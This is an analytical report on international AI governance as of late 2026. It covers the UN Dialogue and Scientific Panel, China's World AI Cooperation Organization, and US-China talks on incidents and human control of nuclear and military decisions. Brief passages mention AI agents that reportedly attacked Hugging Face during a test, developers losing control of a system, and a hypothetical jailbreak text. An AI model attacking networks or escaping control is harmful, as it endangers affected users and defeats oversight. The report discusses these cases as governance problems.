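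Jia Guide spoke for China at the Dialogue on bridging AI divides. Ten days later China put its organisational effort into WAICO. China Daily reported that when Fu Cong was asked about regulation at his briefing on 31 July, he said that too much of it stifles innovation, but that giving companies free rein would expose societies to AI's dangers. Many American officials would agree with at least the first point. Fu's answer suggests that China wants the UN to be the main forum but not to regulate frontier developers very strictly.

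### The American objection

The United States did not stop the August 2025 resolution, but at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The next day the United States stayed away from the meeting that launched the Dialogue, though Microsoft and Meta took part, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

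China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same Council debate that countries should develop norms and standards by international consensus, and complained of "artificially imposed technological barriers". CSIS sees China using the UN to weaken American leadership in AI. The US government had made countering Chinese influence in bodies like the UN a stated policy that July. CSIS points out that Kratsios proposed to do this by reducing the bodies' role, whereas an earlier administration might have tried to lead them.

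CSIS concludes that Washington's rejection makes the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, because meaningful rules are difficult without the country that leads in AI. The damage from the objection depends on what other governments want from the UN. They can hold the Dialogue, and the co-chairs can summarize it, whether or not Americans attend. The Panel can still publish its report, and the General Assembly can outvote the United States, as it did over nuclear command.

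Governments will find the objection harder to avoid in 2027, when they try to agree on common understandings. If American diplomats take part, they can hold out for weak wording, because any agreement needs consensus. If they stay away, the others may agree on stronger wording that American companies don't have to follow, and Chinese officials would then have a good reason to refuse limits that apply only to Chinese companies.

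A year after Kratsios dismissed extreme risk, his government agreed to talk to China about AI incidents. Trump still rejected global rules in November 2026. By then, therefore, the United States objected to the forum and to binding rules, but no longer to discussing serious dangers with another government.

### Killer robots and a digital compact

Long before Kratsios spoke, the UN had found some AI questions much easier to negotiate than others. Xu compares the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, which could choose and attack targets without a human decision, with the negotiations that led to the Global Digital Compact.

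In November 2013, governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with more than 120 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. After three informal meetings, they set up a formal expert group, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven principles, including that humans remain accountable for decisions to use weapons. But governments still disagree about whether to write a treaty on autonomous weapons, what it should prohibit and which weapons it should cover.

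The Non-Aligned Movement, which consists mostly of developing countries, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2018 the United States argued that more precise weapons could spare civilians and that existing principles of the laws of war applied to these weapons. Russia warned against rushing into a definition that might hold back technology. China wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal defines the category narrowly. To count as "unacceptable", a weapon has to be lethal, autonomous, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate and able to evolve. A weapon with a working off switch would presumably fall outside the ban. China promises to strengthen the voice of developing countries, but many of them want a stricter rule on these weapons than it has proposed.

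The Compact took far less time. Governments adopted it by consensus in September 2024, after several rounds of drafting that began that April. They disagreed mainly about how much authority the UN should have over AI. The wording for the UN's role changed from "central" in the first draft to "vital" in May, "critical" in June and finally "important". Xu explains that the United States wanted little or no UN role, while the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted a central or leading one.

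Even this was hard to agree on. The chairs twice circulated a text that would pass if nobody objected by a deadline, and both times somebody objected. Australia and others wanted changes on data flows and AI governance, and then the developing countries complained about broad language on human rights. Negotiators also began with a reference to safety standards for non-military AI and ended by limiting the whole Compact to the non-military domain.

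Governments at the UN have been able to agree on who takes part, what AI should do for development, and how large a role the UN may claim. When they disagreed about that role, they could choose a weaker adjective. Softer wording could not resolve their disagreement on weapons, because a country either keeps the right to build a certain kind of drone or gives it up.

Xu warns against comparing the two processes too simply. The weapons talks are about a possible legally binding treaty, while the Compact was never meant to be one. The warning is fair, because the Compact might also have stalled if anyone had tried to make its AI provisions binding. How far talks get depends on the strength of the commitment asked of governments as well as on the subject.

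Frontier testing formally belongs with the Compact because most of the models are civilian, but in other respects it looks more like the weapons. A strict rule would fall mainly on the United States and China, which both regard their AI industries as a source of national power, and it would require their companies to reveal things they prefer to keep secret. The Compact's success therefore doesn't show that the UN could soon agree on compulsory tests. Agreement on common terms, or on a voluntary form for reporting incidents, seems much more likely.

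Xu is more hopeful about binding rules. Xu thinks that even great powers need them to avoid major risks and miscalculation, and that the weapons talks are likely to produce new breakthroughs. But according to the article, their outcome depends on the will of the United States, Russia and China, and on whether a catastrophe happens first.

### Left out on purpose, or not achieved

The table shows what governments wrote into each text. It treats the Panel and the Dialogue separately, although one resolution created both.

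| Text | Testing | Incident reporting | Red lines | Verification | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building resolution, July 2024 | Mentioned once, as a stage in a system's life | No | No | No | Encourages more, commits no sum |
| China's action plan, September 2024 | Not among its five goals | Not among its five goals | Not among its five goals | Not among its five goals | Not among its five goals |
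| Panel's mandate, August 2025 | No, reviews existing research only | No | No, reports cannot prescribe | No | Existing resources and voluntary gifts |
| Dialogue's mandate, August 2025 | No, but safe AI is a topic | No | No | No, but accountability is a topic | Existing resources and voluntary gifts |

Many of these gaps are deliberate. It would be unfair to judge a resolution about training and infrastructure as an arms control treaty, or to fault the Panel for its silence on nuclear command, which governments forbade it to discuss. Governments also chose a scientific panel that informs but does not regulate. If its members could issue orders, governments would probably try harder to control who was appointed and what they wrote.

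But governments also chose the mandates. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, finds that the UN has consistently treated AI as a matter of economic development and its spread as inevitable. It has asked how more countries can join the AI economy while managing the risks. McNeil worries mainly that this approach will deepen dependence on large technology companies in rich countries. It also leaves little room for asking whether a company should build or release a particular model.

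The capacity-building resolution's lack of funding is a more serious omission, because it undermines the resolution's own purpose of helping countries that lack computers, data and trained staff. The Assembly provided no new funds and asked the Secretary-General to use existing resources to report on these countries' difficulties. Two years later the Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. One resolution could not have closed that gap in two years, but the Assembly could have specified who would pay for the help. The Panel suggested that a global fund proposed by Guterres might help.

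The UN route's record on testing and incident reporting is harder to judge. Both are largely civilian matters, and the Dialogue's topics are broad enough to include them, so governments cannot blame the mandate if they never reach agreement. But by December 2026 they had held only one full meeting, and they had received the Panel's evidence just a few days before it. Xu notes that the UN agreed on a working definition of internet governance in 2005 but does not yet have one for AI.

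The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and a new annual report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should be ready in time for it, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Governments will then have to decide which priorities they share. They could ask for modest measures, such as common terms for serious incidents or a way for smaller countries to see the results of tests done elsewhere. If they have read that safety depends on the goodwill of developers and still agree only on skills and access, it will be much harder to explain that result by saying the UN lacked the mandate.

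## What the World AI Cooperation Organization is set up to do

China designed WAICO to do work that UN resolutions on AI mostly just encourage, such as training people, finding suppliers for countries that need AI systems, and making technical standards compatible. The founding agreement also commits members to safe AI, but safety testing is not one of WAICO's three announced priorities. China is the only member whose companies build frontier models. WAICO's design is easier to judge than its work because China was still setting it up in November 2026.

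### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration made it policy to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. No country formally announced that it would take part until the day of the signing, almost a year later, according to a Reuters report in HuffPost Greece (2026). Some journalists had mistaken the proposal for a finished institution. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that China had launched the body, and listed training, research partnerships and shared open-source models among its offers.

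Xi took the idea to the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Trump had met Xi in nearby Busan two days earlier and then flown home. On 4 November the Chinese and Russian governments said they were ready to work together on the proposal, TASS (2025) reported, and President Putin endorsed it in talks with Xi the following February, according to Interfax (2026). By June 2026 China was speeding up its preparations for the organization, CGTN (2026) reported from a government press conference.

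On 16 July, 29 governments signed the founding agreement. Several sent senior officials, including deputy prime ministers from Laos, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, the last of whom is also his country's minister for AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, mostly through their ambassadors in China, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that there were 38 founding members, though Yicai's report of his remarks (2026) does not name the latest one.

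Signing a treaty usually commits a government only to seek approval at home. China's legislature gave its approval on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, and Guo said China was the first member to ratify. Vesti.ru (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had then signed a decree accepting the agreement. He instructed the Russian Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government, which keeps the official record of who has joined.

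Klerk.ru reports that the agreement entered into force on 26 November. This could be right, but only if the treaty needs very few ratifications, since China became the first to ratify it just 20 days earlier. Member states met in Beijing that month, but that doesn't confirm the date, because governments often hold preparatory meetings before a treaty is in force. On 9 November, Guo was still promising to turn WAICO into a working body.

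### The members

SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists 37 of WAICO's 38 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts Russia as an Asian country.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
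| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half the world's land and people. That is a little high, since their populations add up to about 3.3 billion, or 40 percent of the world's people, including 1.4 billion in China.

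Many of the largest developing countries have not signed the WAICO agreement, including India, Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh and Mexico. Neither has Thailand, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at WAIC and called for AI to fight online scams and human trafficking, according to Caixin Global. More than 140 countries sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building, almost four times as many as have signed the agreement. Unlike sponsoring a resolution, joining an organization requires domestic approval and perhaps money, so some governments may just be slow, and others may be waiting to see what membership brings.

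No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. In 2015, however, Britain, France and Germany joined another China-led institution, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, even though Washington had urged its allies to stay out.

Ludovika, a Hungarian university's news site, attributes the American absence to Washington's hostility to regulating AI, and the European absence to the EU's own AI law, which it thinks is probably incompatible with WAICO's approach. But WAICO has not proposed to regulate anyone, so American rivalry with China seems a likelier reason for the US to stay out. Ludovika also believes that countries in the wider Council of Europe, which promotes human rights, are staying away because they approach AI differently. But Serbia, a Council member, signed on the first day, and Georgia, another member, signed two weeks later.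 Georgia had already signed the Council's own AI convention in 2024, so some governments evidently don't see this as a choice between two camps.

Of the 37 listed members, only China trains frontier models. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, told Interfax that Russia is one of the few countries with large language models of its own, but a national model can be far less capable than the leading ones. SESEC notes that most members' technical abilities are still limited. WAICO brings together one leading producer and many countries that mainly use AI. That membership suits training and technology transfer but gives WAICO a narrow base for rules on frontier development.

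### The Council and its unanswered questions

SESEC reports that under the founding agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and can grant observer status to intergovernmental organizations and non-member countries. Any state may apply for membership.

SESEC also reported after the signing that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. Neither its summary nor the Chinese Foreign Ministry's explains how the Council votes or who pays for the Secretariat. If the Council decides by consensus, China could certainly block decisions, and in theory so could a small member such as Lesotho. Under majority voting, the smaller members could outvote China, which might be reluctant to allow that in an organization it has set up in its own largest city.

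A third possibility is to give bigger contributors more votes. China holds about a quarter of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, enough to block the most important decisions, which need a three-quarters majority. This would suit WAICO's biggest contributor, but it would be awkward for an organization whose founder demands equality among states.

If China supplies most of the budget, the Secretariat's staff will find it harder to criticise a Chinese company's product, even if nobody tells them not to. If members contributed according to their national income instead, the Secretariat would be more independent but would probably have much less to spend, since many members are poor.

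Russia's Foreign Ministry promised to help improve how WAICO works so that it considers "the interests and priorities of all its members", according to a TASS report carried by Rambler (2026). The wording is vague, but it suggests that at least one large member does not want China to settle the details alone.

### Training, trade and standards

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges between policymakers. The second is to match countries that need AI with organizations that can supply it, and to encourage open-source development. The third is to help the UN carry out its development goals and the Global Digital Compact.

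Matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers would be useful. A health ministry in Lesotho may want software to read chest X-rays without knowing which companies make it, what it should cost or whether it works on the machines in rural hospitals. WAICO staff could collect such requests, find suppliers and introduce the ministry to another member that has already bought a similar system. If a Chinese open model were suitable, the staff could help a local firm adapt it.

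But introducing buyers to sellers could conflict with safety, because an organization that does this will want sales to go through and may be reluctant to report that a supplier's product failed a test. The conflict is sharper because most of the suppliers will probably be Chinese. The meeting where WAICO began was also a trade fair, with agreements for 32 AI projects in Shanghai worth more than 40.9 billion yuan ($6.05 billion), according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Grigorenko also hopes that WAICO will help promote Russian products abroad. WAICO could limit the problem by keeping any testing team separate from the staff who arrange purchases, and by publishing test results.

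RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) describes more technical functions. RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications agencies, expects WAICO to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source development. This could let a small ministry move patient records from one supplier's program to another's without paying for a new system. Harmonised standards can also lock buyers in if everyone settles on a format that one country's companies already use.

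The Business Times column argues that WAICO can influence how the world applies AI without any formal authority. Standards are the clearest example. SESEC compares the organization to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether its members will shape standards together or simply adopt China's.

### Five thousand training places

Xi's promise of 5,000 AI training places over five years is a Chinese commitment to developing countries in general, so a country doesn't need to join WAICO to benefit. The Group of 77 lists 134 members including China. Dividing the places equally among the other 133 gives:

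5,000 ÷ 133 ≈ 38 places per country over five years

38 ÷ 5 ≈ 7.6 places per country per year

Equal shares would be strange, because Dominica has about 70,000 people and Ethiopia about 130 million. Roughly 5.5 billion people live in developing countries outside China, so dividing the places by population would give one for every 1.1 million. Ethiopia would get about 120 over the five years and Dominica none. If China instead reserved all the places for the other 37 WAICO members, they would get an average of about 135 each, or 27 a year.

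Seven or eight people a year could still matter in a small government. Testing an AI system before a hospital buys it takes a handful of capable people, and five years of training places could supply them if the courses are long enough and the graduates stay in public service. A two-week seminar would teach an official what to ask a supplier, but probably not how to check the answer. Training 38 engineers to test models properly would help Zambia more than sending several hundred officials on short visits.

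China plans centres to help six groupings apply AI. According to Caixin Global, these are BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, and the regional blocs of Southeast Asia (ASEAN) and of Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC). A centre could, for instance, help farmers identify crop diseases or help cities manage traffic.

These groupings include many countries that have stayed out of WAICO. Only 13 of the African Union's 55 members are on SESEC's list, and India, which has also stayed out, belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. A government could therefore use a centre without joining WAICO, which is good for the people it serves but weakens one of the practical reasons to join. WAICO could also end up competing with China's own programmes for staff and money.

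Some leaders at the conference wanted more than training. According to Caixin Global, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office. Meeting Hun Manet's request would cost far more than a training course because it would require buying chips and paying for electricity.

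### A complement to the UN, or a way around it

WAICO is legally separate from the UN, though it invokes the UN Charter, and Xue Lan considers the two complementary. Russia's Foreign Ministry said that WAICO should treat the UN as the central place for discussing AI and support UN negotiations. WAICO's commitment to implement the Global Digital Compact supports the view that the two are complementary, because the UN has already approved that work.

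Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported. The remark is friendly, but it traces the organization to a Chinese proposal and gives it no UN authority. Guterres also described substantial work for the UN itself, saying that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building and that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development, according to Caixin Global. WAICO and the fund will complement each other if WAICO trains people the fund cannot afford to train, but they will waste money that poor countries badly need if they run separate courses for the same officials.

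SESEC is more doubtful about China's intentions. It sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative system of governance instead of accepting existing rules. It also sees WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, which operates under the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. This view has some support. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and keeps its treaty records, and had also promoted a World Data Organization in Beijing. However, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, so for them, at least, WAICO is an additional source of help rather than a replacement.

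Training is unlikely to undermine the UN, whoever provides it, but WAICO standards could, because the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already works on AI standards. So do two large international standards bodies outside the UN. If WAICO's members agreed on their own way of certifying medical AI before these bodies finished theirs, companies selling both to WAICO members and to countries that use the other bodies' standards would need two certificates. That would add to the "maze of rules" that Xue complains about. WAICO could avoid this by helping members apply existing standards and sending their objections to the bodies that write them.

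WAICO's membership limits how far it could replace the UN. Its 38 members leave out 155 of the UN's 193, and it cannot claim to represent the Global South while India and Nigeria are outside it. China seems to want more members. In October 2026, Guo invited more countries to join and insisted that each has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, according to Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*. If another hundred governments accepted, WAICO would look much more like a universal forum, and the risk to the UN's central role would grow.

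### The comparison with Pax Silica

Li proposed WAICO more than four months before the United States launched Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 with allies such as Japan, South Korea and Australia to secure their supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. WAICO therefore cannot have started as an answer to Pax Silica, although some people in Washington regard it as one, as Xiao Qian noted. But China may have worked harder to recruit members once the American group existed. The timing would fit, because nearly a year passed between Li's speech and the signing.

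Pax Silica tries to make the industrial supply chain more secure for its participants, so countries with important factories, minerals or capital are the most useful to it. India, which joined in February 2026, has factories and engineers to contribute, while Lesotho would have had little reason to expect an invitation. WAICO is open to any state and has so far offered training, introductions and standards.

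Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the World AI Conference that AI governance should cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics. If WAICO began to arrange chip supplies among its members, American officials would have a stronger reason to see it as a rival bloc, especially because Russia and Iran belong to it. They might also suspect that any computing power it shared would help armies under American sanctions. That suspicion would make cooperation on safety harder, even for members that only want to use AI in schools.

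### Safety without the United States

The agreement commits WAICO to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC adds that the organization aims to reduce risks and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy systems. The three priorities do not include a programme of testing or incident reporting to pursue these aims. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 (2026) reported that Wang Yi explained WAICO's purpose to Pakistan's foreign minister on the day of the signing and spoke of international consensus, practical cooperation, capacity-building and avoiding a new divide. Guo's account on 9 November also focused on practical cooperation and skills.

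At WAIC, Guterres asked countries to go further and recognise one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and deciding who is liable for harm, according to Caixin Global's summary. WAICO could work on this without changing its structure, because its Council can create working groups and the agreement already covers exchanges between policymakers. Members are starting to suggest additions, with Iran asking for a department on AI ethics.

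WAICO's best opportunity is to improve the safety of Chinese open models, which many of its members are likely to use. Suppose engineers at a bank in Nairobi discover that a short piece of text bypasses the safeguards of one of these models. They could report it to the Secretariat, which would tell the Chinese developer privately and warn other members once a fix was ready. Nobody could recall the copies already in circulation, but careful users would install the fix. This process would not require American agreement. Members could also test the models in Amharic, Swahili and other languages that the developers may have neglected, and report any failures to them.

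Preventing a dangerous release would be much harder. China would have to let other members ask one of its companies to keep a model closed, and those members would have to give up a free product they want. Under consensus voting, China could refuse. Majority voting might not help either, because most members use and benefit from open models. WAICO can therefore probably do more to help its members manage the effects of the models Chinese companies publish than to decide which models those companies should publish.

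WAICO can do less about American models. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face began in a test run by an American company, and WAICO has no way to obtain that company's logs or make it stop the test. A shared warning might help members protect their own networks, but the information would have to come from Washington or the company. If the United States became an observer, it might be able to exchange technical advice with WAICO without the commitments of membership, but WAICO would still have no power over American developers.

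WAICO would struggle to respond if developers lost control of an AI system, even a Chinese one. Its members could ask for an explanation, but few have specialists who could tell whether it was true, and the agreement as SESEC describes it includes no right to inspect a laboratory. If an accident in Hangzhou spread to American networks, the Chinese government would also have to persuade Washington that it was not an attack. WAICO's secretariat would be poorly placed to do that because it is in Shanghai and its host is one of the two parties.

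## What direct talks with Washington have produced

In September 2026, Beijing and Washington agreed to set up an AI incident channel so that each could tell the other that an accident was not an attack. By late November, neither government had said publicly who would answer it. They had also agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and, according to Washington, that humans should be involved in other major military operations. These agreements are between the countries that matter most, but they are only a few sentences long, and outsiders cannot tell whether either government has changed what it does.

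### Geneva, May 2024

Xi and Biden agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' comparison of the delegations, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although the ministry's arms control department handles negotiations on AI governance. The Chinese delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology.

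Geopolitechs concludes that China saw the meeting mainly as part of managing relations with the United States, while the Americans came for a professional exchange about AI risks. The choice of department to lead the Chinese team supports this. But China also sent officials from its internet regulator and industry ministry, who could have discussed testing because both agencies help write the country's AI rules.

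Both governments called the meeting constructive. The Americans also described it as candid, and the Chinese as in-depth and professional. They disagreed about what should follow. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the Chinese side supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and offered to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards. The Americans did not say whether they wanted to negotiate rules at the UN. According to Geopolitechs, they seemed reluctant even to use words like "rules" or "standards", and acknowledged only that "global consensus" was important.

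In Geneva, China also protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, and the United States complained about the misuse of AI, particularly by China. Geopolitechs interprets the American complaint as a reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The officials at the talks were unlikely to settle either complaint.

The meeting produced no agreed text beyond the general view that AI brings opportunities and risks. Geopolitechs called it a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but considered it a success that the two sides could discuss AI calmly at all. It expected a second round, but none took place for more than two years.

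### The nuclear statement

The best-known agreement between the two countries on AI came in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The subject was slightly surprising for a first agreement. In a January 2024 article, published by CSIS in translation as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua expected more common ground outside traditional security, for example on crime, terrorism and ways of identifying AI-generated video. They pointed out that the United States had just dropped a passage on human control of nuclear launches from its own declaration on military AI. They thought this was because nuclear forces are sensitive, AI is widespread and inspections are difficult.

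The Lima statement avoids these difficulties because it requires very little. It commits each president to leave the decision to launch with a person, but it does not require either government to describe its command system, tell the other when it installs new software, or keep AI out of the sensors and communications that inform the decision.

Neither government can check that the other is keeping its word, so the first clear evidence of a violation might be a missile launch. The satellites that count missile silos can't show what a computer in a command bunker is allowed to do. An inspector invited to watch an exercise might see an officer give the order, but would not know how far a program had narrowed the officer's choices beforehand, or whether an engineer would change the program the following week.

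The promise probably required little of either side, since no public evidence suggests that either planned to let a machine start a nuclear war. But an officer in either country who objects to automating part of the launch decision can now cite the president's commitment. The two governments could also use the agreed sentence as the basis for a more detailed agreement, though they had not done so by November 2026.

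### Two years without a second round

Neither government seems to have explained publicly why Geneva had no sequel. Both contributed to the delay.

The Biden administration expanded the chip controls four times, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). When Trump returned to office in January 2025, his officials were suspicious of AI safety as a subject. Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Although there was a gap in talks on AI, the administration kept in touch with Beijing through the Treasury.

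China raised the export controls in AI talks, though it is unlikely to have expected the US officials there to lift them. It was also selective about joining other governments. A week after the Geneva talks, it did not join the statement that governments issued at an AI summit in Seoul, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' commitments there.

After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, members of the Trump administration began to see a case for some regulation, according to one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary government oversight for 30 days before a model's release. Another contributor says that Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos and did not get it. Beijing therefore faced a model that its experts could not examine and that might be used against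 its networks.

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in The Straits Times that Trump also feels freer to approve talks because he believes the United States is ahead. If that is right, the United States may be willing to talk only as long as its lead appears safe.

At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. A few days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the governments would talk but gave no date or agenda.

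### Did the September talks happen?

China and the United States discussed AI in September 2026, but during trade consultations rather than in a separate meeting. On 7 September, when reporters asked about plans for talks within weeks, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication, Xinhua reported. Two weeks later, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Bessent led the delegations to the trade consultations. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges on AI as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent called the meeting as a whole "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

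The talks have gained authority since 2024. He Lifeng and Bessent are much more senior than the officials who went to Geneva, and they can take a proposal directly to their presidents, which an acting envoy usually cannot. But the talks may have lost some expertise. Both men work mainly on economic issues, and neither government has published a list of the AI specialists who accompanied them.

The presidents met in Washington a few days later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government instead announced the dialogue and the incident channel in its own summary of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both texts, which differ in small but telling ways:

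| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both texts describe the purpose of the talks as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Both also refer to a "next" exchange, so the White House seems to have accepted that at least one had already taken place. Neither text commits the two governments to joint tests, limits on developers or a date for opening the channel.

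The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not adopt the term. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, whereas the administration uses it for AI in general. An incident agreement that covered "super intelligence" would need to define it, or someone could argue that the agreement excluded ordinary products such as shopping assistants.

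### From the summit to Shenzhen

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, which she did not name, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). Her answer implies that the Foreign Ministry was not in charge. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, later reported that preparations were under way within the trade consultations.

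Holding AI talks within the trade framework ties them to trade, the subject most likely to disrupt them. On 6 November He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in which the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI safety.

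Bessent set out the most detailed public agenda four days later, in a speech in New York. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgement in command. This agenda was wider than the one he had given in May. Xiao Qian also worries about misunderstandings between governments, so on this point the American agenda had moved closer to that of some Chinese scholars.

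In a 12 November editorial, the state newspaper China Daily supported dialogue to prevent misuse but called it contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was therefore running the safety talks while helping to decide how much computing power Chinese companies could rent. A Chinese official would have good reason to worry that Bessent would misuse what he learned in the talks, though this overlap doesn't show that he would.

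Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump, in remarks during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people should watch.

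After the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought some guardrails, at least minimal ones, would be a good thing. When asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. His opposition to global rules still leaves room for an understanding with China, but without definitions officials would have very little to carry out.

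The following day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding may still matter if both presidents tell their armed forces to follow it, but the only public evidence of it comes from the US side.

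The military promise would also be harder to keep than the nuclear one. A president may have only minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but that is one decision, and everyone recognises it as momentous. Commanders in an ordinary battle make thousands of smaller decisions, and the side that makes them faster may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces hope to use AI to act faster than their opponents. He thinks that, without clear limits, commanders on any side could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under pressure. If they approved each recommendation in two seconds, humans would still be involved, but with less control than most people would want.

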